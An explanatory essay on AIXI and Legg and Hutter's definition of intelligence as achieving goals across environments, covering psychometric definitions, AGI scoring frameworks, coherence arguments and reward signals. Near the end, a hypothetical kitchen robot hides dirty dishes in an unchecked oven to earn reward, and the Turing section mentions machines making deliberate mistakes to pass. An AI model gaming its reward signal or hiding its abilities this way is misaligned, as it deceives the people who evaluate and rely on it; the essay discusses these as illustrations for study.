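# AIXI and the definition of intelligence as reward maximisation

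## The difficulty of defining intelligence

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000. It describes the best any system could do at pursuing its goals in a world it does not know beforehand, given unlimited computation. No computer can meet that requirement, so researchers study AIXI as a theoretical standard.

Calling such an agent the most intelligent one possible requires a definition of intelligence, and computer science had been slow to produce one. In his doctoral thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*, which Hutter supervised, Legg (2008) complained that books on artificial intelligence (AI) rarely discuss what intelligence is, and that those that do usually mention the Turing test, call the concept poorly defined and move on to algorithms. The lack of a clear definition persists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released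 its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the breadth of a human mind, had arrived. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

### Lists of abilities

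The obvious way to define intelligence is to list its components. In 1938 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone listed seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, facility with numbers, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. In 1967 J. P. Guilford classified mental acts by content, operation and product, which combined to give 120 separate abilities, later 150. Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which is popular with the public, also has seven, but they include musical and bodily intelligence and two that concern understanding oneself and other people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) review these theories and repeat the standard criticism of Guilford's, that nobody can feasibly measure such precise combinations individually.

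Psychologists agree more than this variety suggests. In 1997 Linda Gottfredson published a statement that 52 experts had signed. They described intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves, "among other things", reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. This is a good description of people, but as a definition it leaves open what the other things are and how much each ability counts.

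The choice of weights matters less when everyone who takes the test is human, because human abilities tend to be correlated. A machine can be superhuman at one item and fail the next, so its score depends more on the weights. Some intelligence tests give points for arithmetic and for remembering digits, which people once considered distinctive of the human mind. Legg and Hutter observe that such tasks are trivial for a machine and therefore reveal little about its intelligence, and that even chess largely reduces to brute-force search. A list of human abilities also omits capacities that people lack. Legg and Hutter prefer to treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities a system has, so they define it by success at achieving goals.

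Some proposed definitions only replace the question with another. Lewis Terman, who adapted the first modern intelligence test for America, defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, but abstract thinking then needs a definition. In 1921, V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge one possesses, which leaves open whether a library is intelligent because it contains knowledge.

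### A single general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He attributed this to a general intelligence, which he called g. To estimate g, researchers give many people several tests, compute the correlation between each pair of tests, and find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this sum typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in human samples. It also predicts educational attainment and job performance, and some psychologists define intelligence as g. This general factor can be compatible with the lists of abilities. In a now popular view, g sits at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities below it and narrow ones at the base.

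An attraction of g is that its weights come from the data, so nobody has to choose them. However, g describes a population rather than an individual, because correlations between tests exist only across many test-takers. Researchers also dispute whether anything in the head corresponds to g. Krakauer separates psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain it, and one can accept the first without accepting the second. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that positive correlations arise easily if different tests draw on overlapping samples of many small mental processes.

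For machines, the population is whatever engineers have built so far. Krakauer ran the analysis on language models, the programs behind chatbots, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of problems) as a test. For 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, one component accounted for 90% of the variation. Larger samples give lower figures, but these are still high by human standards. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found 66% across 591 models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. An early study of 29 models, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

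These numbers are weaker evidence of a general ability than they look, for reasons Krakauer himself gives. Later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything, which is enough to make the benchmarks correlate. The models also learned from overlapping portions of the internet, and their developers tune them to the same well-known benchmarks. The general factor may also be weakening. On a set of four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to train models specifically for reasoning. The last figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence. Still, if a change in training methods can strengthen or weaken the general factor, that factor is a poor candidate for what intelligence is.

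### Intelligence as what the tests measure

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as "what is measured by intelligence tests." Legg and Hutter do not find this as facetious as it sounds. If intelligence is no particular skill and shows only indirectly in many kinds of performance, then pointing to the tests may be the most concrete way to define it. The tests also work well for people. Alfred Binet's original test of 1905 gave children 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits, and the results predicted how the children would do at school. The tests that developed from it are among the most reliable instruments in psychology.

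An IQ score, however, measures a person relative to other people. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Later testers fitted the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100. Legg and Hutter object to using a relative score for machines because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the distribution shifts with every technical advance. Krakauer's general score for language models, for example, sets the weakest model in his sample, Llama 2 70B Chat, at 0 and the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview of 2024, at 100. A stronger model would need either a score above 100 or a new scale.

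Human intelligence tests are also useful largely because their scores predict other abilities. People with large vocabularies tend to do well at other things, so a vocabulary test is informative, but this correlation doesn't hold for a program that has merely stored the answers. Animal researchers met a similar problem long ago, because it is unclear what outcome should validate an intelligence test for a rat. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

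Boring's definition of intelligence as what the tests measure can run into difficulty even when a test for machines is well designed. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a program has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects any company's model to the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. Under Boring's definition, the same model has two very different amounts of intelligence, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either figure.

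In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator cannot reliably pick it out. The test requires no theory of intelligence, and it can cover many abilities because the conversation can turn to any subject. But it measures how closely a machine resembles a person in conversation, so a machine may have to hide an ability in order to pass. For example, a machine that adds large numbers instantly gives itself away. Turing recognised this problem. In his sample dialogue the respondent pauses for about thirty seconds over an addition and then gets it wrong, and he suggested that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes. The test also excludes anything that cannot converse, such as a dog or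 a chess program. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that could also rank flies, robots and prediction algorithms.

### Scoring machines on human abilities

Researchers have meanwhile returned, for good reasons, to defining intelligence by lists of abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult", and they score systems against that standard as a percentage. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchical map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on test scores. One version of the map has 16 broad abilities (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical and sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and use ten.

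Each of the ten is worth 10 points, which they divide among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives up to 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for picking up an unstated rule from feedback. The paper describes the tasks and supplies sample questions, and a human grader then judges whether a model can do them, with the help of the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models:

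| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

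The uneven scores across domains are the best argument for the method. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics but none in long-term memory storage, because it could not durably learn anything from its interactions. A single overall score would have hidden such weaknesses, as would the workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which developers give a model very long inputs to compensate for missing memory or attach a search tool to compensate for unreliable recall. The examiner also cannot choose which domains to test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts it as a strength that an existing psychological theory fixes the ten domains in advance, so that no system can pass by excelling at a favourable few.

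The theory does not fix the total in the same way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that examiners still choose the weights and how to adapt human tests to machines, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 74%. If the total were instead the geometric mean of the ten scores, it would fall to zero, because one of the scores is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) re-scores both models so that strong abilities cannot make up for weak ones. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

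The published scores are also out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used their figures that November. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times, so the 57% is a poor guide to how today's models would score.

Google DeepMind published its own list of ten faculties in March 2026, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026): perception, generation (of text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to a machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the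 percentage of people the machine outperforms on each faculty. These percentages have a clearer meaning than points out of ten, though they again measure performance relative to other people, as IQ does. The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a DeepMind contest to fill these gaps.

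Both teams drew on research into human cognition, but their lists of ten differ. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed, whereas Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues also list metacognition and social cognition as separate items. They admit that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines already have abilities no human has, such as perceiving by lidar (measuring distance with laser light).

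Shane Legg co-wrote the DeepMind list almost twenty years after he and Hutter argued for a definition of intelligence that doesn't rely on a list of abilities. He has not obviously changed his mind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), which he and Hutter co-wrote the same year, treats Universal AI, the theory to which AIXI belongs, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. The two projects are compatible if one keeps measurement separate from definition. *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes tasks, which are measuring instruments, from abilities, which are constructs inferred from the measurements. A list of human abilities can be a good instrument for comparing machines with people and still leave open what intelligence is in a system unlike a person.

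### Agents, environments and the Two Coins Game

Legg and Hutter build their own account on a vocabulary that mentions no abilities at all. An *agent* is a system that receives inputs and chooses outputs. It may be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. Everything it interacts with is its *environment*. The two take turns. The environment sends an *observation*, which is whatever the agent gets to see, together with a *reward*, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent responds with an *action*, and the next turn begins. With o for observations, r for rewards and a for actions, the sequence so far is the *history*:

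o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ …

A *policy* is a rule that assigns to every possible history either an action or a probability for each action. The theory treats an agent as its policy and ignores how the agent works inside. The environment is likewise a set of probabilities for each possible next observation and reward, given the history. The *value* of a policy in an environment is the expected total reward from following it there.

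Legg and Hutter illustrate the terms with the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. The game then repeats with the same odds. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is one dollar or zero.

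Two fair coins can fall in four equally likely ways, two of which show exactly one head. A guess of 1 therefore wins with probability 1/2, and guesses of 0 and 2 each win with probability 1/4. Earlier tosses don't affect later ones, so the best policy is to guess 1 every time, whatever the history. Over ten rounds its value is $5, compared with $2.50 for always guessing 2.

With biased coins the best guess may change. If each coin lands heads with probability p, the guesses 0, 1 and 2 win with probabilities (1 − p)², 2p(1 − p) and p².

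| Chance of heads (p) | Guess 0 wins | Guess 1 wins | Guess 2 wins | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 2 |

Guessing 2 is best when p² exceeds 2p(1 − p), which happens when p is above 2/3. By symmetry, guessing 0 is best when p is below 1/3. With a milder bias, 1 is still the best guess.

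A player who does not know p has to learn it from the history. This is fairly easy here because the guess does not affect the coins and the player sees how they fell even after a wrong guess, so counting heads is enough. In chess, by contrast, every move changes what the player will face next. Suppose the coins have p = 0.8, and a player guesses 1 for ten rounds, sees about 16 heads in 20 tosses, and guesses 2 from then on. Over a hundred rounds, that player can expect about $61. Always guessing 2 would earn slightly more from these coins, $64 on average, but only $25 from fair ones, where the player who counts would most likely stay with 1 and earn about $50.

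## The argument for defining intelligence by goals

The Two Coins Game lets an observer grade players by their winnings alone, without any theory of how they think. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argued for treating intelligence in general this way. His argument takes one paragraph and has four steps:

1. Intelligence has many facets, such as creativity, pattern recognition, learning, deduction, language and survival.
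2. A formal definition that covers every facet seems difficult to give.
3. One can formulate most of the known facets, if not all, as the maximisation of some utility function.
4. It is therefore enough to study systems that pursue goals.

A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For a chess player it could be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Hutter also describes broader goals, writing that animals and people have the biological goal of surviving and spreading, and that AI systems should have the goal of being useful to humans.

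The first two steps are easy to grant. Hutter says only that a complete definition seems difficult, and the trouble over how to weight the abilities in a list supports him. The argument depends mostly on the claim about utility functions, which he supports with examples but does not prove. For some abilities, it is enough to invent a task that rewards them directly. An agent can earn reward for a correct proof, which takes deduction, or for a move that depends on something it saw fifty moves earlier, which takes memory. Creativity is harder because someone has to decide which outputs are creative before giving the reward. This shifts the problem of defining creativity to the judge, and Legg and Hutter criticised Terman's definition of intelligence for the same kind of shift.

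In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) argues less directly. Creative people are often more successful than unimaginative ones, so an agent built purely for success should turn out to be creative wherever creativity helps. He treats about a dozen traits in a similar way. Planning is part of AIXI's formula, but deductive logic is not, and Hutter would like to see a proof that AIXI learns to reason logically because this helps it collect reward. He leaves consciousness to philosophers and admits that most of his claims about the other traits have not yet been proved. His argument is therefore plausible for any ability that improves performance, but he gives no argument for traits that don't affect it.

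A single goal is not enough to define intelligence. If the goal were to survive and spread, bacteria would do very well, as Legg and Hutter remarked when discussing tests of animal intelligence. Hutter also notes that, except in special cases, nobody knows in advance which utility function or environment an agent will face, so an intelligent system has to cope with many of both.

### Ten definitions by psychologists

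Legg and Hutter reached the same position through psychology. They collected ten expert definitions of human intelligence that, in their view, shared a perspective. W. F. Dearborn called intelligence the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience". W. V. Bingham defined it as an organism's ability to solve new problems. David Wechsler, whose IQ tests are still widely used, described it as the capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. Robert Sternberg defined it as skill in achieving whatever you want in life within your own society, such as good grades or a career in basketball.

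These definitions all describe an individual dealing with something external, such as a problem or a situation. Many also refer to success or profit, which makes sense only if the individual is trying to achieve something, although they don't specify what. Their emphasis on learning and adaptation implies that the individual does not fully know the environment beforehand. Legg and Hutter combine these features and define intelligence informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

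The ten experts agree partly because Legg and Hutter chose them for their similarity. Some of their definitions fit a goal-based one only with a little interpretation. S. S. Colvin, for example, defined intelligence by how well a person has learned, or can learn, to adjust to the environment, and people sometimes adjust by giving up a goal. The survey is also not independent support for AIXI. Legg and Hutter say they derived their formal measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. They had the mathematics before they consulted the psychologists, so the survey mainly shows that it is compatible with much of what psychologists have said.

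Legg and Hutter also discuss definitions outside the ten, such as Herbert Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity". By this definition a young child would be highly intelligent, whereas a definition based on present performance favours the adult. They see this as a disagreement about time scale. Solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, while solving it eventually may only require trying a vast number of possibilities. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

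Under this definition, the abilities on Gottfredson's list contribute to intelligence but are not part of what the word means. An agent that cannot plan, for example, will fail wherever success depends on planning. Legg and Hutter regard abilities as causes, intelligence as their combined effect, and success as the evidence for it. The drawback for engineers is that the definition does not specify which abilities to build.

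### What becomes easier

*An Introduction to AIXI*, a blog post for readers with some mathematics, recommends the approach because it avoids "the messy specifics of intelligence" and leaves a single number to maximise, which gives the word "best" an exact meaning. In two rounds of the Two Coins Game, a player who does not guess at random has three options for the first guess, and three for the second guess after each of the three possible results of the first toss. This makes 3 × 3³ = 81 policies. Anyone can work out the expected winnings of each policy, and with fair coins none has expected winnings above $1. Three rounds allow 3¹³ policies, about 1.6 million, but the method is the same.

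Hutter notes that such a search can always find the best policy if the environment is known and the numbers of actions, perceptions and time steps are finite. He does not think this remarkable, because knowing the environment fully removes the real difficulty. But the quantity to maximise stays the same when the environment is unknown, and an agent that has only probabilities for the possible environments can maximise its expected reward across them.

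The same arithmetic applies to a person, a program that counts heads and a list of prepared answers, because each of them is a policy. Theorists can therefore prove statements about every possible agent. For example, they can prove that no player can expect more than $1 from two rounds with fair coins. Binet thought of intelligence as sound judgement. To prove a comparable claim about the agent with the soundest judgement, theorists would first have to turn judgement into a quantity.

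Hutter expects a formal definition to benefit the field, because researchers could use it to compare rival approaches and judge overall progress. He points out that concepts such as energy, temperature and infinity became far more useful once scientists had made them precise. He answers the objection that intelligence is too complicated for a short formula by noting that repeating the step z → z² + c generates endlessly intricate fractals. This shows that a short rule can have complicated results, but not that intelligence comes from such a rule.

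### Earlier definitions by goals

*An Introduction to AIXI* describes AIXI as "one of the earliest" toy (deliberately simplified) models of intelligence, but the idea of describing systems by their goals is much older. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study both animals and machines through their inputs and outputs, leaving out their internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the animal or machine stands in a definite relation to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because its movement leads to no particular final condition.

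Rosenblueth and colleagues also ranked purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. The three suggested that humans may differ from other mammals in being able to make higher-order predictions. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that their paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the paper became central to the foundation of cybernetics, a new science of complex systems.

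The 1943 paper already contains Legg and Hutter's basic picture, in which an observer judges a system by what it does in pursuit of a goal. However, the paper has no measure of success across many goals and does not cover learning in an unknown environment.

Legg and Hutter quote later definitions that came closer to their own. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, wrote of behaviour that suits a system's goals and adapts to the demands of its environment. In 1991 James Albus defined intelligence as acting appropriately in an uncertain environment, where the appropriate action is the one that makes success more likely. In 1995, five years before AIXI, David Fogel called a system intelligent if it generates "adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments", which is almost Legg and Hutter's wording. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name,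 defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig built their standard AI textbook, first published in 1995, around the rational agent, a system that chooses the actions it expects to lead to the best results. Hutter classifies approaches to AI by whether they concern thinking or acting, and whether they judge a system against a human or a rational standard. He places his own theory, along with a growing share of AI research, in the category of systems that act rationally.

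The second most common criticism Legg and Hutter heard at conferences was that everybody already knew this. They replied that nobody had combined the ingredients in this way before, and that they had also argued at length that the result deserves to be called intelligence.

AIXI came late among definitions of intelligence by goals, but it was one of the first full mathematical models of a general agent. With Fogel's one-sentence definition, we cannot determine which of two agents is more intelligent, or what the most intelligent one would do. Hutter specified an agent completely, apart from a few technical choices, and he believes that his is the first "sound and complete" mathematical theory of rational intelligence. Much of the mathematics was older. The theory of optimal decisions in a known environment goes back to the 1940s and 1950s, and Ray Solomonoff published his theory of prediction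 in 1964.

### Does every behaviour have a goal?

Hutter's claim that the facets of intelligence maximise some utility function may be true simply because all behaviour does, which would make the claim uninteresting. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point about an argument, put forward by some people, that very capable AI systems will pursue goals. That argument relies on *coherence arguments*, which start from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause and conclude that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility. For example, suppose someone will pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, a penny to swap coffee for juice and a penny to swap juice for tea. After three swaps, this person has the same tea and three pennies less.

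In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Ronny Fernandez summarises Shah's objection to inferring that a system has a goal from the fact that it maximises a utility function. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed.

It is easy to construct the utility function. Let π(h) be the action that a policy π takes after history h, and define

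U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

A utility function that rewards whatever a policy does only restates the policy's behaviour, so the policy earns the maximum at every step. A player who guesses 2 in every round with fair coins perfectly maximises the number of times someone guesses 2. Even a clock maximises the number of ticks that come at the right moment, although Rosenblueth and colleagues denied that it had a purpose.

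Legg and Hutter avoid the problem by making the reward part of the environment, so nobody can choose it afterwards to fit the agent. With fair coins, the player who always guesses 2 still earns only half as much as the best policy, whatever utility function one invents to match those guesses. Hutter's claim about the facets of intelligence needs the same restriction. For each facet, one should be able to name a goal before looking at the agent's behaviour, and agents that lack that facet should be worse at achieving the goal.

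Specifying the rewards only partly removes the difficulty. One possible environment resembles the coin game but pays a dollar for every guess of 2, however the coins fall. If every environment counted equally, a policy's losses in some could cancel its gains in others. Some critics have argued on this basis, citing the "No Free Lunch" theorem, that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they give simpler environments more weight. Whether the definition has any content therefore depends on these weights as well as on the rewards.

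Fernandez thinks that Shah's argument is technically sound but leaves out a connection between utility and goals. Fernandez proposes calling behaviour goal-directed if the shortest way to describe it is to say what it maximises. "It hits the ship" is a short description of what a homing torpedo does, but a utility function constructed for a clock is no shorter than an account of its mechanism. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah and argues that coherence arguments do imply a pressure on systems to pursue goals. Both replies concern whether a system really has a goal, whereas Legg and Hutter's definition requires only that somebody can grade the system against one.

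### Intelligence without goals

Legg and Hutter concede that an agent without an objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they say its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This overlooks systems that only predict. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3, released in 2020, only to predict how a text continues. Its training did not reward it for the effects of its words on anybody, yet it could translate, summarise and answer questions. These abilities are easy to observe and have practical uses.

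In 1999 Matthew Mahoney anticipated systems of this kind when he proposed replacing the Turing test with a test of text compression, an idea included in Legg and Hutter's survey. Compression and prediction are mathematically equivalent, because a program that gives a high probability to the next character can store that character in few bits. When Legg and Hutter wrote, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people needed about 1 because they can draw on general knowledge and follow the argument of a text. A program that compressed dialogue extremely well could predict which replies a person was likely to give, and so could pass the Turing test. Hutter took the idea seriously enough to launch a prize in 2006 for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia.

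Legg and Hutter mention the criticism that a powerful compressor might not be easy to turn into a general-purpose AI. Chatbots weaken that criticism somewhat, because developers built them from text predictors, but this took further training that rewarded good answers.

A defender of the definition can reply that an examiner can reward correct predictions. The predictor then succeeds at the examiner's goal, whether or not it has one of its own. It may still do badly in many other environments, since predicting a chess player's move is different from finding the move that wins. Legg and Hutter criticise the C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s, on similar grounds. A person or program taking the test continues sequences of letters, such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m) or the harder a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g). The answers do not affect what comes next. Legg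 and Hutter say of another test with this limitation that success in the real world requires one to "be more than an insightful spectator".

A system that could achieve goals but doesn't try is a more awkward case. Imagine a machine that has an accurate model of the world, including the consequences of everything it might do, but chooses its actions with a random number generator. By Legg and Hutter's definition, it is exactly as intelligent as the random number generator alone. People who think of intelligence as a kind of knowledge or understanding will find this absurd. Legg and Hutter can accept it because they set out to measure what a system does.

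### Look-up tables and the Chinese room

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up prepared replies in an enormous table. Such a machine does not seem intelligent. The example is a problem for any test that considers only external behaviour, and it applies especially well to Legg and Hutter's definition, because their agent is only a rule that assigns actions to histories. For a hundred rounds of the Two Coins Game, a table with a guess for every possible series of earlier results would have about 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ entries. A short program that counts heads could produce the same guesses, and the theory treats the table and the program as the same agent.

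Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" and reply that they do not care how the machine works. A machine that can solve a huge range of problems is remarkable, even if it is absurdly inefficient. Their definition also ignores how the machine came about, so it does not support the further reply that the intelligence went into computing the answers in the table.

Other researchers wanted to consider how a system works internally. David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed that a machine taking the Turing test should also need a compressed representation of the subject, which would exclude machines that look up their answers in a giant table. Ricardo Gudwin, whose definition otherwise resembles Legg and Hutter's, thought that evaluators should examine a system's architecture and algorithms.

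John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is a related argument about understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions written in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. The answers make sense to a Chinese speaker outside, but the person in the room understands none of them. Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding.

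Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding affects an agent's performance in some well-defined situation, their measure already takes it into account, because the measure covers all such situations. If it has no such effect, they consider it irrelevant to their aim, which is to build powerful and flexible machines. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and free will, without denying that these exist. The reply is consistent, but it will satisfy only people who share that aim, because it leaves open whether the room thinks.

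### Limited resources and efficient learning

In 1995 the AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Ray Kurzweil similarly defined it as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals, and Newell and Simon spoke of appropriate behaviour within some limits of speed and complexity. By Wang's definition, AIXI is hardly the most intelligent agent possible and may not be intelligent at all, because it never runs short of computation.

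Legg and Hutter consider adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong". If such limits are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition need not mention them. If they are not, and somebody discovered a vastly more powerful form of computation, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is much smaller. They treat efficiency, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation, as a separate quantity, and regard increasing it as a key goal of AI.

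The rat is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size, but a weaker one against Wang, who sees intelligence as a way of coping with scarcity. Hutter himself observes that playing chess perfectly is trivial with unlimited computation. If people admire a chess master for finding a good move without examining every possible continuation, then a machine that examines them all lacks the quality they admire. Hutter answers that other problems, such as driving a car or surviving in nature, remain hard even with unlimited computation because just stating them precisely is a challenge.

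Legg and Hutter's measure does account for how efficiently an agent learns from experience, because a slow learner misses rewards. With the coins that land heads 80% of the time, a player who switched to the better guess after fifty rounds instead of ten would expect $48 from a hundred rounds instead of about $61. The time spent calculating each guess would not affect the winnings. The definition therefore penalises an agent for needing more experience but not for needing more computation, and Legg and Hutter's arguments do not fully explain why it should treat the two differently.

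In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the first version of the ARC benchmark, François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise. He argued that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. His definition gives a clear answer to Block. The giant table has practically no intelligence, however well it performs, because it contained all its answers from the start and acquires no skills.

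In practice, Chollet's definition and Legg and Hutter's will often agree. No machine of feasible size can hold prepared answers for every environment, so an agent that succeeds in a wide range of them must be good at learning. The definitions differ on prior knowledge. If two agents earn the same rewards, but one began with an encyclopedia and the other with nothing, Legg and Hutter rate them as equals, while Chollet gives the second more credit. AIXI does well by his standard in this respect because, as Hutter says, it starts with essentially no knowledge about our world.

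## Reward as a way of stating a goal

Legg and Hutter define intelligence by success at achieving goals, but the agent in their framework receives only rewards, not a statement of its goal. A reward signal differs from a goal, a utility function and the designer's intention, although people often treat them as the same.

The kitchen robot example in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) helps to separate the designer's intention, the goal, the utility function and the reward signal. Suppose the designer intends the robot to make a family's life easier, and gives it the goal of keeping the kitchen clean. A utility function over outcomes or histories makes this goal exact by specifying, for example, whether a spotless kitchen with one broken plate is better than a messy one with none. The reward signal is the number the robot actually receives, perhaps from a person who inspects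 the kitchen occasionally. If the inspector never opens the oven, a robot that hides dirty dishes there will earn a high reward for a history with low utility. In the Two Coins Game, the prize money serves as all four, so the differences don't show.

### Why Legg and Hutter use a reward channel

Legg and Hutter let an agent find out its goal through a separate channel that indicates only how good its current situation is. They don't build the goal into the agent because each agent would then have only one, and they want to test agents on many. They also don't rely on explaining the goal in words, as people usually do with each other. Explanations don't work well even on dogs and cats, and a general measure of intelligence cannot depend on every agent understanding language.

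They compare this to training an animal. Researchers cannot tell a rat what an experiment is about, so they reward the behaviour they want with food. The animal's goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it always wants more food, but flexible in a broader sense, because the trainer can make the food depend on performing a trick or solving a puzzle. Likewise, the agent always tries to maximise reward, but the environment determines what earns it. An examiner can therefore set the agent any task just by specifying an environment.

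Animal researchers know well that this method mixes up solving a task with discovering what the task is. Someone who knows the rules of the Two Coins Game can guess 1 from the first round, but a player who sees only coins and payments must first work out that the guess is supposed to match the number of heads. Low early winnings could therefore mean that the player is bad at predicting coins or just slow to learn the rules. Chatbots avoid this problem because they can read the rules.

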